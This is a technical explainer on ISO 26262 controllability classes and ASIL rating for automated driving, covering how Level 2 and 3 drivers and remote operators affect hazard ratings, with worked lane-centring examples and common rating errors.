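# Controllability Classes C0 to C3 and Capability Requirements for Human Supervisors of Automated Driving

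## Controllability, automated driving and the people who supervise it

Controllability is a rating safety engineers use for how likely the people involved in a dangerous road event are to avoid harm by reacting in time. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the scale from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). In an ordinary car, avoiding harm depends mostly on the driver, who watches the road and feels the steering pull. In automated driving, the driver may be reading when the trouble starts and need several seconds to resume control, or the only person able to help may be in a distant control room and see the scene only through cameras.

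### Functional safety and the risk rating

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a dead chip, or from a systematic one, such as a software error present in every car of the series. According to *ISO 26262 for Control Design for AVs* (2018), a fault matters to functional safety only if it makes the system depart from its intended behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) does not address whether the intended behaviour is itself safe, because its scope excludes the "nominal performance" of the electronics.

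Engineers rate risk early in development, in what ISO calls the concept phase. They first define the system under study, then ask what it could do wrong and in which driving situations. They rate each hazardous event, which combines a hazard, such as unwanted steering, with a driving situation, such as travelling at 120 km/h beside a lorry. Severity (S0 to S3) is how bad the injuries would be, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the driving situation arises, and controllability is how likely the driver, the passengers or people nearby are to prevent the harm. These three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D bringing the strictest development requirements. A result of QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

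The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2018), worked through this phase for a generic lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. It derived five safety goals for the whole vehicle.

Good controllability lowers the ASIL. A manufacturer who assumes an alert and capable driver therefore has less to prove about the electronics, and the safety case depends partly on that assumption.

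### Who acts when the automation fails or reaches its limit

SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For Levels 2, 3 and 4, a safety engineer mostly needs to know who must act when the automation fails or reaches its limit.

The limit is the boundary of the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. If any one of those conditions is missing, the car is outside the domain, even if every component works.

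At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it recognises only some objects and events. The driver must watch for the rest and correct the system's errors, acting immediately and often without a warning.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, and the driver may stop watching the road. When the system detects a failure or an approaching limit, it issues a takeover request (SAE International's term is "request to intervene"), and the driver must resume driving. SAE International calls the driver's readiness to respond "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can notice a ringing telephone without having monitored it. Receptivity also covers failures that any driver would feel. The driver has to act after a tyre blow-out, whether or not the system issues a request, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a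 side mirror.

At Level 4 the system must handle a failure or limit itself. It performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling on to the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights, to reach a stable stop, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. A person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. Some Level 3 cars can also perform this manoeuvre, but only in some circumstances, such as when the shoulder is free. Others stop in their lane if the driver ignores the takeover request. SAE International classifies this last resort separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy", because it is a function of the vehicle and begins after the automation has disengaged.

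SAE International states that a level expresses the manufacturer's design intent and that no set of tests could establish it. The level does not describe what people actually do, so a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) records the common view that sleeping, or leaving the driver's seat, is unacceptable at Levels 2 and 3. It also notes that at Level 3 reading a book or watching a film can count as the driver's primary task, since driving no longer is. An engineer can therefore learn from the level whom the design relies on, but not whether that person can do the job.

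In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. A manufacturer whose safety case relies on a human will need evidence about the human too. UN terms differ somewhat from SAE International's. A takeover request is a "transition demand" in UN rules, and a draft proposal of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

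### The supervising roles

SAE International reserves the verb "supervise" for drivers at Levels 1 and 2. A safety analysis may also depend on other people, so "supervisor" here means anyone the design relies on to monitor, assist or take over from the automation, in the vehicle or remotely.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can do | How fast help must come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | The road, directly, and the system's displays | Steer, brake and override at any moment | At once, often with no warning |
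| Level 3 fallback driver | Perhaps a book or a screen; the road only after looking up | Resume driving, or bring the car to a safe stop | Within seconds of a takeover request or an evident failure |
| Safety driver on board during trials | The road, directly, and usually displays of the system's state | The same as a Level 2 driver, even if the system under test is meant for Level 4 | At once, often with no warning |
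| Remote monitor | Status data, alerts and perhaps camera pictures, often from several vehicles | Notice trouble and call in an assistant, a driver or the emergency services | As the operating company decides; the vehicle has to stay safe meanwhile |
| Remote assistant | Camera pictures and other data from a vehicle that needs help | Give information or advice, or approve a path; the vehicle keeps driving itself | No real-time requirement |
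| Remote driver | Video from the vehicle, with a transmission delay | Steer, accelerate and brake | Continuously, in real time |

The remote monitor row describes a typical arrangement, because SAE International has no such category and there is no agreed definition to hold a company to. A safety driver does much the same work as a Level 2 driver, but a prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 remains Level 4 when a safety driver is present.

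Remote roles are easier to tell apart by whether the work must be done in real time than by job title. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, collected the names in use and found no common scheme; Waymo, for example, had "fleet response" specialists and Nissan "mobility managers". Remote assistance has no real-time requirement because the vehicle keeps doing all the driving, even if that means standing still until an answer arrives. Remote driving must be done in real time. When a remote driver takes the controls of a Level 4 vehicle, Bogdoll and colleagues classify the vehicle as Level 1 or 2 for as long as that lasts.

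A company can misclassify its automated driving service in a way that affects safety. Suppose it describes the service as Level 4 with remote assistance, but in some situations the vehicle cannot reach a safe stop unless someone in the control room takes over within a few seconds. By SAE International's definitions, that feature is Level 3, and the person in the control room is a remote fallback driver.

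The line between assisting and driving is also not entirely clear. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant identifies it through the cameras as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Bogdoll and colleagues object that classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the automation is supposed to perform alone, and they find it unclear where such help belongs. The objection matters in practice because an assistant with no deadline can still make a bad judgement. If the bag is full of rubble, the vehicle will drive into it, and a requirement on reaction time would not catch the error.

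### Faults, and systems that are not good enough

An automated car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. Its camera system may mistake a road sign for a car ahead, making the car brake hard on an open motorway. Its designers may have left an unusual sign out of the specification, so the system has no correct response to it. Such cases fall outside ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended functionality is safe, according to the companion standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022).

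ISO 21448 deals with that assumption. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and centres on functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, some particular feature of the situation, turns it into hazardous behaviour. ISO accepts that these insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but separates them because they need different remedies. For example, more reliable hardware does not help a camera that works perfectly but cannot interpret what is in front of it.

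Both standards address the human role. ISO 21448 expressly covers remote operation and assistance where these can lead to hazards, along with confusing displays and foreseeable misuse. In one worked example, a Level 2 motorway assistant uses a camera to check whether the driver is attentive. For harm to occur, one triggering condition must make the system follow a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive and miss the error, and a second triggering condition must stop the camera from detecting the inattention. ISO classes the driver's lapse as "indirect misuse", which does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it less controllable. Controllability thus depends on the driver's state at that moment, which depends partly on a camera that can also fail.

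Neither standard gives figures for how often supervisors have to deal with faults and how often with insufficiencies. SAE International's examples include many of both. Drivers have to cope with a failed camera, a failed radar sensor and a burst tyre, and a remote driver brings home a delivery vehicle that has parked itself after a system failure. But Level 3 drivers also get takeover requests when all the equipment is working, because of a crash scene, emergency crews sending traffic off the motorway, or faded lane lines. Both examples of remote assistance, the bag and an unannounced construction site, involve no failure at all. These examples are not a sample of real traffic, so they cannot establish the proportions, but they show that a supervisor may be needed when nothing has failed.

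This limits what a controllability class can do. Under ISO 26262, engineers assign it to events that begin with a malfunction, so a complete and correct set of classes might not cover the construction site or the bag. C2 or C3 is also only a rough measure of how likely people are to avoid the harm, and it does not describe what they would have to see, understand and do to avoid it. Anyone who trains remote assistants or designs a takeover request needs those details.

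### A motorway without lane markings

A car is travelling at 120 km/h in a motorway lane 3.75 metres wide when its system loses the lane markings. The front camera may have failed, which is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. Or a road crew may have resurfaced the carriageway and not yet painted the lines, in which case the camera is working and the event falls under ISO 21448.

The driver of a Level 2 car has very little time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of its lane has just under a metre to spare on each side. At 33 metres per second, a car pointing one degree off course drifts sideways at about 0.6 metres per second, so its wheels reach the edge of the lane after about 1.7 seconds. The system may signal that it is switching off, or it may steer along a seam in the asphalt without warning. In either case, a driver who is watching the road can use the barrier, the other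 cars and the edge of the tarmac to judge where the lane should run, and needs only to hold the wheel.

At Level 3, the driver may be reading a book when the lane markings disappear. SAE International describes a nearly identical case, in which the system bridges a short gap in the markings using a digital map or the car in front, and issues a takeover request if the gap goes on too long. The system then keeps driving for at least several seconds. The driver has to put the book down, work out where the lane is on a road with no lines, and take the wheel. A failed camera could lead to the same request and the same task, provided that the system can hold the lane with its other sensors in the meantime, so the driver doesn't need to know which of the two standards the engineers used.

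If the car is instead a Level 4 vehicle with no driver and the supervisor is in a control room, the car slows down, pulls on to the shoulder by itself and requests help. The remote assistant does not have to intervene within the 1.7-second drift, but should still act promptly because the car is standing beside fast traffic. On the resurfaced road, the assistant sees a clear image of black asphalt, can judge where the lane lies from the barrier and the passing traffic, and may approve a path for the vehicle. The broken camera is much worse. If the control room gets its forward view from that same camera, the automation and the supervisor both lose that view, whereas a driver could still see through the windscreen. The assistant then has no basis for approving any path, and should leave the car where it is and send someone to fetch it.

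## Assigning a controllability class to a hazardous event

### Whose reactions count

Under ISO 26262, an event is controllable to the extent that the "persons involved" can prevent a specified harm by reacting in time, sometimes with help from external measures. The EU-funded glossary entry *Controllability* (CCAM Taxonomy, 2025) quotes this definition from the 2018 edition, with a note that these persons can include the driver, passengers and people near the outside of the vehicle. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) quotes the same definition and note from the 2011 edition. Some papers replace "the persons involved" with "the driver" when they quote the definition, which makes it narrower than the standard.

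The broader wording matters most at low speed. If a car creeps forward by itself in a car park, the driver may brake or, as the consultancy Kugler Maag points out, a pedestrian may jump out of the way. Either reaction prevents the harm. The note's examples do not include a remote operator, but the words "can include" leave the list open. Whether an analysis should count a remote operator depends on more than the definition.

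An analyst must first name a specific accident, such as a head-on collision after the car leaves its lane, and then ask whether the people involved could prevent it.

An external measure is something outside the system under analysis, which ISO calls the "item". Becker and colleagues give an example in which the risk rating depends on where the analyst draws the item's boundary. Suppose a car swerves without a command to do so. If the item is the brake system, the analyst assumes the driver can still steer to correct the swerve, and the risk rating may be low. If the item is the steering system, the driver may have only the brakes left, and the same swerve may get a higher rating.

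### The four classes

ISO describes each class briefly in words. The percentages that engineers usually quote for the classes come from Annex B of Part 3, which ISO marks as "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

| Class | Description | People who can usually avoid the harm | Failures per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure | No figure |
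| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | 10 at most |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more, but under 99% | More than 10, up to 100 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | More than 100 |

C0 is for events that drivers can handle with almost no difficulty, and these events need no ASIL. The usual case is the loss of an assistance function that isn't needed for safe driving. Engineers may also argue for C0 where a regulation already specifies how the function must perform and experience shows that drivers cope.

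C3 is by far the widest class because it has no lower limit. It includes events that 85% of drivers would get through unharmed and events that nobody could do anything about. This rarely matters for ordinary cars, since both kinds of event require the strictest treatment of the electronics, but it is a real limitation when assessing how much a supervisor helps. An event is C3 whether a supervisor prevents the accident 80% of the time or no supervisor is present, so anyone comparing the two cases needs the success rate itself.

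### The driver and the car behind the rating

The rating assumes a driver who is fit to drive (not exhausted, for example), has a licence and obeys traffic law, including the general duty to take care, but who may still make mistakes. Analysts must also allow for misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

In a Level 2 car, these two assumptions lead to quite different answers about whether the driver could prevent the harm. A driver who obeys the rules watches the road, but it is foreseeable that some drivers will look at their phones after a few uneventful weeks. ISO 26262 gives no formula for choosing between the assumptions, so Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 twice, once for each kind of driver.

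The rating also leaves out the item's own safety mechanisms. The ASIL determines how strictly engineers must develop those mechanisms. If an analyst counted a backup sensor when rating the event, the ASIL would be lower, and engineers could then develop that same sensor less rigorously. Becker and colleagues therefore ignored redundant and diverse sensors during the hazard analysis and considered them only when they wrote the safety requirements. They treated fault detection, diagnostics and driver alerts the same way.

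The exclusion of alerts covers the Level 3 takeover request, which is an alert from the item. An analyst who rates a failure on the assumption that the request will arrive in time has already counted one of the item's safety mechanisms. The failure might itself prevent the request from appearing, leaving the driver without a warning or the time the design allowed for taking over.

### From three ratings to an ASIL

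One method in ISO 26262 rates severity with the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which medical researchers use to grade injuries from 0 to 6. An event is S3 if the probability of a grade 5 or 6 injury is above 10%. Kugler Maag warns against confusing exposure with how often the fault occurs. In the lane-centring analysis, Becker and colleagues rate exposure to a situation as E4 if the situation takes up more than 10% of operating time.

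ISO 26262 contains a table that turns every combination of S, E and C into a result. Nobody needs to memorise it, because adding the three class numbers gives the same answers:

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

The rule reproduces all 36 cells of the table, half of which are QM. ISO notes that QM is not an ASIL. The rule works only for classes numbered 1 and above. For example, S3, E4 and C0 add up to 7, which would give ASIL A, but the table has no column for C0 and the event gets no ASIL.

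A car is travelling at between 100 and 130 km/h on a divided highway, with the driver making no manoeuvre, when its lane-centring system steers too little and the car runs off the road into a rigid obstacle. Severity is S3 because the crash could well be fatal, and exposure is E4 because this kind of driving is common. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (Becker et al., 2018) rates this event C1 for a Level 1 car, whose driver is paying attention. Adding the three numbers gives 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. For a Level 2 car whose driver is not paying attention, the report rates the event C3, which raises the sum to 10 and the result to ASIL D. A rating of C2 would have given ASIL C.

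The road, fault and obstacle are the same in both ratings, so the difference between ASIL B and ASIL D comes entirely from a judgement about the driver. Near the boundaries between classes, a very small change in that judgement can alter the rating. The electronics need ASIL C if 90% of drivers can avoid this crash, but ASIL D if only 89% can.

### How an assumed driver changed a lane-centring analysis

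Becker and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, analysed a generic system rather than a particular product. One of their two methods for finding hazards was a hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply a list of guidewords, such as "loss of function", "incorrect direction" or "locked function", to each function of a system. For example, applying "incorrect direction" to the function that calculates how much to steer identifies a malfunction in which the system steers right when it should steer left. The team applied seven guidewords to 24 functions and found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard.

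The other method, systems-theoretic process analysis, starts from the commands that pass between the driver, the controller and the rest of the car. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous for each command to come too late, too strongly or not at all. One of these commands was the driver resuming steering. This analysis yielded 48 unsafe actions. The team then merged the results of both methods into five hazards.

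The team defined 48 driving situations from four variables: speed, road type, whether the driver was carrying out a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and whether pedestrians were present. They rated every hazard in every situation and assigned each hazard the highest ASIL it received, as ISO 26262 requires.

| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
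|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane or the road | B | D |
| The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane or the road | D | D |
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| The system obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D |

The ratings for individual situations explain the difference between the first two rows. When a Level 1 system steers too little, NHTSA lists C1 for all 24 situations in which the driver is making no manoeuvre and C0 for the 24 in which the driver is making one, probably because a driver who is changing lanes is already steering. When the system steers too much, the class is C3 in all 32 situations above 40 km/h, even though the driver is paying attention. At lower speeds it is C1 or C2.

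Becker and colleagues defined the excessive steering hazard without a limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel, so an attentive driver can do little about it. Actual products may have such a limit (they mention 3 newton-metres as an example), and a designer can set it low enough for the driver to overpower the system by hand. An analyst who treated the limit as a fixed property of the item would probably assign a milder class, but would then have to show that no malfunction could remove the limit.

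The other four hazards go from B to D when the analyst stops assuming an attentive driver. Becker and colleagues justify the change with reports that drivers were misusing Level 2 systems and with studies of how long distracted drivers take to respond. In a study of lane departure warnings, disengaged drivers began to steer about 700 milliseconds after a sound or vibration, and the cars went at most about a metre over the line. Other studies suggested that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

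In the motorway example, the car reached the edge of its lane after about 1.7 seconds, so a driver who responds in 0.7 seconds has a good chance and one who needs 10 seconds has none. The shorter figure is probably too favourable, because it describes drivers who were already steering when a lane departure warning sounded, whereas a Level 2 driver may have no hands on the wheel. It is also measured from the warning, a mechanism that the rating is supposed to exclude. Choosing C3 was therefore reasonable, although there was little evidence for it in 2018.

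Becker and colleagues assigned C3 to Levels 3, 4 and 5, but for different reasons. At Level 3, the driver may not be engaged enough to respond promptly, and an alert may come too late to help. For Levels 4 and 5, they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262. Some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and no rule requires manufacturers to fit another system that could catch the failure, so they chose the most conservative class. A Level 3 driver who usually manages to take over and a Level 5 passenger with no controls therefore receive the same rating, because C3 has no lower limit on controllability.

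The lower ratings for an engaged Level 2 driver depend on monitoring that can fail. Becker and colleagues apply these ratings to systems designed to ensure that the driver stays engaged, using sensors that check, for example, whether the driver is holding the wheel. Their analysis treats those sensors as part of the lane-centring system. If the sensors fail and report a sleeping driver as attentive, the result is a bad transfer of control, the fourth hazard in the table. The team rated that hazard at ASIL B on the assumption that the driver is engaged, but a sensor failure would put that assumption in doubt. A more cautious analyst would use the rating for the disengaged driver, ASIL D, for any malfunction that disables the monitoring.

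### Common errors in choosing a class

Engineers who work on a system poorly represent the people who will drive it, because they know what the fault feels like. A test driver on a closed track usually knows that a fault is coming, so has a foot near the brake and both hands on the wheel, and may control nearly every failure. The driver assumed in the standard has a licence, is fit to drive and is not expecting a fault. Tests with experts can therefore show that an event is uncontrollable, since ordinary drivers will hardly do better, but not that it is C1.

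The controllability classes depend on the slowest 1% and the slowest 10% of drivers, so it is an error to rate a hazardous event by the average result. Kugler Maag describes controllability in terms of the abilities of "average drivers", which is sound advice if it means ordinary people instead of racing drivers.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose that in the motorway example harm follows unless the driver corrects the car's course within 1.7 seconds, and that drivers' response times are normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. The average driver has half a second to spare, but 1.7 seconds is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so about 89% of drivers are fast enough and the event is C3. It would be C2 if drivers had 1.71 seconds, and C1 if they had about 2.13 seconds. Real response times tend to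 have a longer tail of slow reactions than a normal distribution, which would raise the time needed for C1.

The most damaging error is to start from the ASIL that the project can afford and choose a controllability class that produces it. At S3 and E4, moving from C3 to C1 lowers the ASIL for the electronics from D to B, and without test data the only justification may be a few confident sentences about alert drivers. One precaution is to record the reasons for the class before working out the ASIL, including who is supposed to react, what they would notice first, what they would have to do and how long they would have. Another engineer can check these details more easily than a claim such as "an attentive driver will correct this", which could be made about almost any event.

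Analysts can also lower the ASIL without changing the controllability class, by dividing driving situations so finely that each is rare. In NHTSA's tables, excessive steering at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway is ASIL D when the driver is making no manoeuvre. During a manoeuvre it is ASIL B, because manoeuvres take up less driving time and exposure falls from E4 to E2. The split does not lower the final rating here, because the team also rated the common situation and kept the highest ASIL. An analysis that listed only rare combinations could assign an ASIL that is too low.

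SAE International's recommended practice J2980, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification*, is partly meant to make ratings more consistent. It offers a method and worked examples for systems that control a vehicle's motion, and covers only hazards that lead to collisions. The shared examples give different teams a common starting point, but teams cannot predict from them what a supervisor in a new role will do, because that depends on the supervisor's task, what they can see and how long they have to respond.

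Even a careful analysis can contain inconsistent ratings. In NHTSA's Level 1 tables, slow driving on an interstate highway with no manoeuvre is rated E4 and S1 for too little steering but E2 and S3 for too much, although the road, speed and expected accident are the same. Exposure describes the driving situation, so it should not change with the fault. In another pair of rows, a slow car hits a pedestrian on an undivided main road, but the severity is S3 for one hazard and S1 for the other.

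These look like clerical errors. They did not affect the five final ratings, which came from faster and more dangerous situations, but they could matter for a narrower product, such as a traffic-jam feature that works only at low speed on interstates. For that feature, excessive steering would be ASIL A with the ratings in the table, but QM with those in the neighbouring row, for slow driving on a divided highway. With a QM rating, the manufacturer would have no ASIL requirements to meet for that hazard.

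Judgement also affects earlier steps of the analysis. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the list of malfunctions depends on how the analyst interprets the guidewords, and they settled disputed points, such as how attentive Level 2 drivers are, by agreement within the team. That process does not measure how consistently raters judge events, which would require separate teams to rate the same events without seeing each other's answers. The most important disagreements would be those that move an event across the 90% or 99% threshold.

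### The next edition of the standard

ISO is revising ISO 26262, but the 2018 classes and definition of controllability apply until the new edition appears. Work on the new Part 3 began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The page lists Part 3 as a working draft, with its title changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". Part 1, which defines controllability, had reached a second working draft by 3 March 2026, when ISO closed the comment period. ISO lists Part 5, on hardware, at the later stage of Draft International Standard, when national standards bodies vote, and gives 14 October 2026 as the date for that stage.

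## Deciding whether a supervisor's intervention may lower the rated risk

When the driver is not driving, an analyst rating a hazardous event can assign C3, which relies on the vehicle's electronics alone to control the risk, or lower the class to C2 or C1 by counting on a person whom the design expects to step in. For a severe accident in a common driving situation, the lower class reduces the ASIL from D to C or B, which makes the electronics cheaper to develop. The manufacturer must then defend the claim that enough people in the supervisor's position would prevent the harm, which for C2 means at least 90%.

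Engineers have for decades lowered a hazard's rated risk when they expect an ordinary driver to be able to control it. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) traces this practice to DRIVE, a group of European road safety projects of the early 1990s. A later project, CAST, simulated vehicle hazards and found that the results correlated with engineers' earlier desk-based ratings. According to Monkhouse, the practice relies on assumptions that nobody needed to question in a manual car: the driver is always in control, is therefore aware of the surroundings, and can keep driving if a faulty system switches itself off.

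Engineers also limited faults to what a driver could handle. In one of Monkhouse's examples, the car may exceed the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 m/s² for no longer than one second. An excess of 1.5 m/s² for one second leaves the car about 5 km/h faster and 0.75 metres further along than the driver intended, which leaves time to brake. In another example, a car with an electric motor in each wheel turns when a fault drives one side harder than the other. Studies of drivers' responses led to a limit of 30 kilowatts of imbalance per tonne. These limits suit drivers who are already steering and using the pedals, so an engineer would need new tests before applying them to a Level 3 car.

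### C3 as the default without a driver

Analysts commonly assume a C3 rating when no driver is present, though ISO 26262 probably does not require that rating in every such case. EE World, an electronics trade site, states that it does, but Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the 2011 edition when they chose C3 for Levels 4 and 5.

If nobody can react, the success rate is zero, so the default of C3 follows from the definition of the classes. But the definition that CCAM Taxonomy quotes also counts people near the vehicle. If a driverless shuttle creeps towards a pedestrian who can see it and step aside, the event may deserve C1 or C2. An analyst who assigns C3 only because the driver's seat is empty has not checked whether anyone else could prevent the harm.

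At Levels 2 and 3 there is a driver, and measurements should determine how much credit to give their intervention. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a study that collected data on hands-free lane centring to find out whether a steering failure is inherently uncontrollable or whether analysts can reasonably expect some control from the driver. The threshold between C2 and C3 is 90%, so a failure would rate C2 if 95% of hands-free drivers recover and C3 if only 85% do.

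*Controllability and Driving Automation* (Shah and Ibarra, 2025) starts from the problem that the default is expensive, even for parts that have nothing to do with automation. A supplier may sell the same component, with the same functions and ways of failing, for cars with and without automation. But in the automated car, the absence of a driver raises the controllability class, so the component has to meet stricter requirements. The supplier pays more for development and can reuse less of its existing work.

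Suppose a fault in the air suspension, a system Monkhouse discusses for ordinary cars, leaves a large off-road vehicle riding too high at motorway speed. A driver feels the car lean in the first bend and slows down. If an analyst rates the event S3, E3 and C1 (ratings invented for illustration), the sum is 7 and the suspension needs ASIL A. If the vehicle has no driver, the controllability rating becomes C3, the sum rises to 9, and the same suspension needs ASIL C.

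Shah and Ibarra describe two options under the present standard: accepting the worst case, or classifying the risk by another method and no longer conforming to the standard. They propose updating the definition of controllability to cover situations in which no human can intervene. The new definition would have to work for vehicles with and without automation. It would also have to preserve the original's principles so that the change does not introduce new risks.

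ASIL C may still be right, although the supplier's complaint is fair. The suspension fails in the same way as before, but there is no longer a driver to slow the vehicle. A lower class would be reasonable only if something else slowed it, such as an automated driving system that detects the extra lean. The present definition mentions external measures only as support for people's reactions, so its wording does not cover a purely automatic response. A new definition could cover one, but the suspension supplier's ASIL would then depend on another company's software.

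The parts that contribute nothing to automation are also hard to identify. In a commentary on SAE International's definitions, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asks whether a brake actuator belongs to the automated driving system. The answer might depend on whether a conventional car would have the same actuator, or whether the manufacturer designed the whole vehicle around automation. Suppliers would have an interest in a narrow definition of the system.

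Adding automation can also undermine a risk rating that engineers gave another system years earlier, if they were counting on the driver to intervene. Monkhouse gives the example of a lane-keeping aid, which nudges a car back when it strays from its lane. Engineers who rated a loss of power steering in the same model assumed that an attentive driver would push harder on the wheel. A driver who needs the lane-keeping aid has quite possibly stopped paying attention, so engineers who add the aid need to recheck the power steering rating.

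### The rule on assumed driver actions

Once engineers have the ASILs, they write the functional safety concept, which sets out how the vehicle will meet each safety goal, for example by detecting a fault, warning the driver and shutting a function down. ISO lets this concept depend on the driver, provided that developers specify any action they assume the driver will take to meet a safety goal and the means available to the driver for taking it.

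The rule is one of the requirements on the functional safety concept in clause 7 of Part 3 of ISO's 2018 edition. A safety case that relies on the rule should quote it from the edition in use, since the numbering may change in the next one.

For a Level 3 car on the motorway without lane markings, the specification "the driver will take over" would not be enough. A usable one would state that, within a given time after the takeover request, the driver looks up, grips the wheel and keeps the car between the barrier and the neighbouring traffic. It would also list what the driver needs to do this: a signal audible to someone absorbed in a book, a wheel that can be turned against the system's resistance, and a display that shows who is in control. Listing these can expose design weaknesses, for example that the failed computer also drives the loudspeaker, so the driver may never hear the request.

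This rule gives engineers a basis in ISO 26262 for supervisor capability requirements, which are testable statements of what a supervisor must perceive, understand, decide and do, and how quickly. If a project manager is sceptical, an engineer can present these requirements as detail that the standard already calls for.

A developer can still specify an action that few drivers could manage, such as a two-second takeover. Clause 7 also covers criteria for safety validation and verification of the concept, and the two-second figure should be tested there. Recording the assumed action in the hazard analysis too, next to the class it supports, helps a reviewer see whether the project has used the same action twice.

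### Counting one takeover twice

Suppose an analyst rates a steering fault in a Level 3 car S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. The analyst then argues that at least 90% of drivers would answer a takeover request in time, and changes the class to C2, which lowers the rating to ASIL C. If a colleague later lists the takeover in the functional safety concept as the measure that meets the ASIL C safety goal, the project has used the same takeover both to lower the ASIL and to meet the safety goal.

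The error is easy to miss because each document looks reasonable by itself. Suppose 95% of drivers take over successfully. If the project had two separate measures that each worked 95% of the time and failed independently, 0.25% of these events would end in harm. With only one measure, 5% would, which is twenty times as many. Engineers do not calculate ASILs this way, but the arithmetic shows roughly how much protection is missing.

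*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) prohibits analysts from counting a vehicle's own fallback function both as making the hazardous event more controllable and as the safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. The paper allows an exception if the fallback's availability is part of the item definition and the analyst can justify it under the assumptions of the hazardous event. The exception needs care because the manufacturer writes the item definition. A fallback that usually works but shares a power supply with the faulty part should not qualify.

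The same prohibition makes sense for human supervisors. Counting the example's takeover in the hazard analysis would also break the rule that the analysis leaves out the item's own safety mechanisms, because the item issues the takeover request. The analyst should therefore keep C3 and let the colleague count the takeover once, in the functional safety concept. The analyst was trying to avoid this expense, but the electronics that detect the fault and issue the request will then normally have to meet ASIL D.

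The analyst can still give a Level 3 driver credit in the rating for noticing something without the item's help, such as the jolt of a sudden swerve. But that driver may be holding a book, so the analyst needs evidence that people in that position can react in time.

### Whether a remote operator is a person involved

The definition allows a remote operator to count as one of the "persons involved", but the operator must also react in time to prevent the specified harm.

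A remote assistant rarely meets this condition while the vehicle is moving. The drifting car in the motorway example leaves about 1.7 seconds to intervene, and an assistant is not required to respond within any such deadline. An assistant can prevent a later accident, for instance by keeping a stopped vehicle from setting off into roadworks, but that is a different hazardous event and needs its own rating.

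The case for lowering the rated risk is much stronger when a remote driver is already steering as the fault occurs, because this person is watching the road and has the controls in hand, like an ordinary driver. But the picture reaches the control room late and the steering command reaches the vehicle late, and both delays use up part of the 1.7 seconds. The remote driver also cannot feel the car pull to one side unless the workstation reproduces the movement.

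Of all the supervisors whose job includes taking the wheel, a remote driver on call provides the weakest grounds for lowering the rated risk. The connection has to work, the operator has to be free to attend to this vehicle, and the operator then has to do the right thing in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the connection works in 99% of events, the operator is free in 95% of the events where it works, and the operator reacts correctly in time in 95% of the events where both conditions are met. The intervention then succeeds in 89.3% of events, which is below the 90% required for C2, so the rating is C3. A company therefore can't justify C2 just by showing that each part of its service works at least 95% of the time.

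Each of these figures also has to apply to the event under analysis. A yearly average could be misleading. A connection that works 99% of the time on ordinary days may work far less often during that event, because the fault that disables the steering computer might also cut power to the modem. A network failure could also stop a dozen vehicles at once, all needing the same operator.

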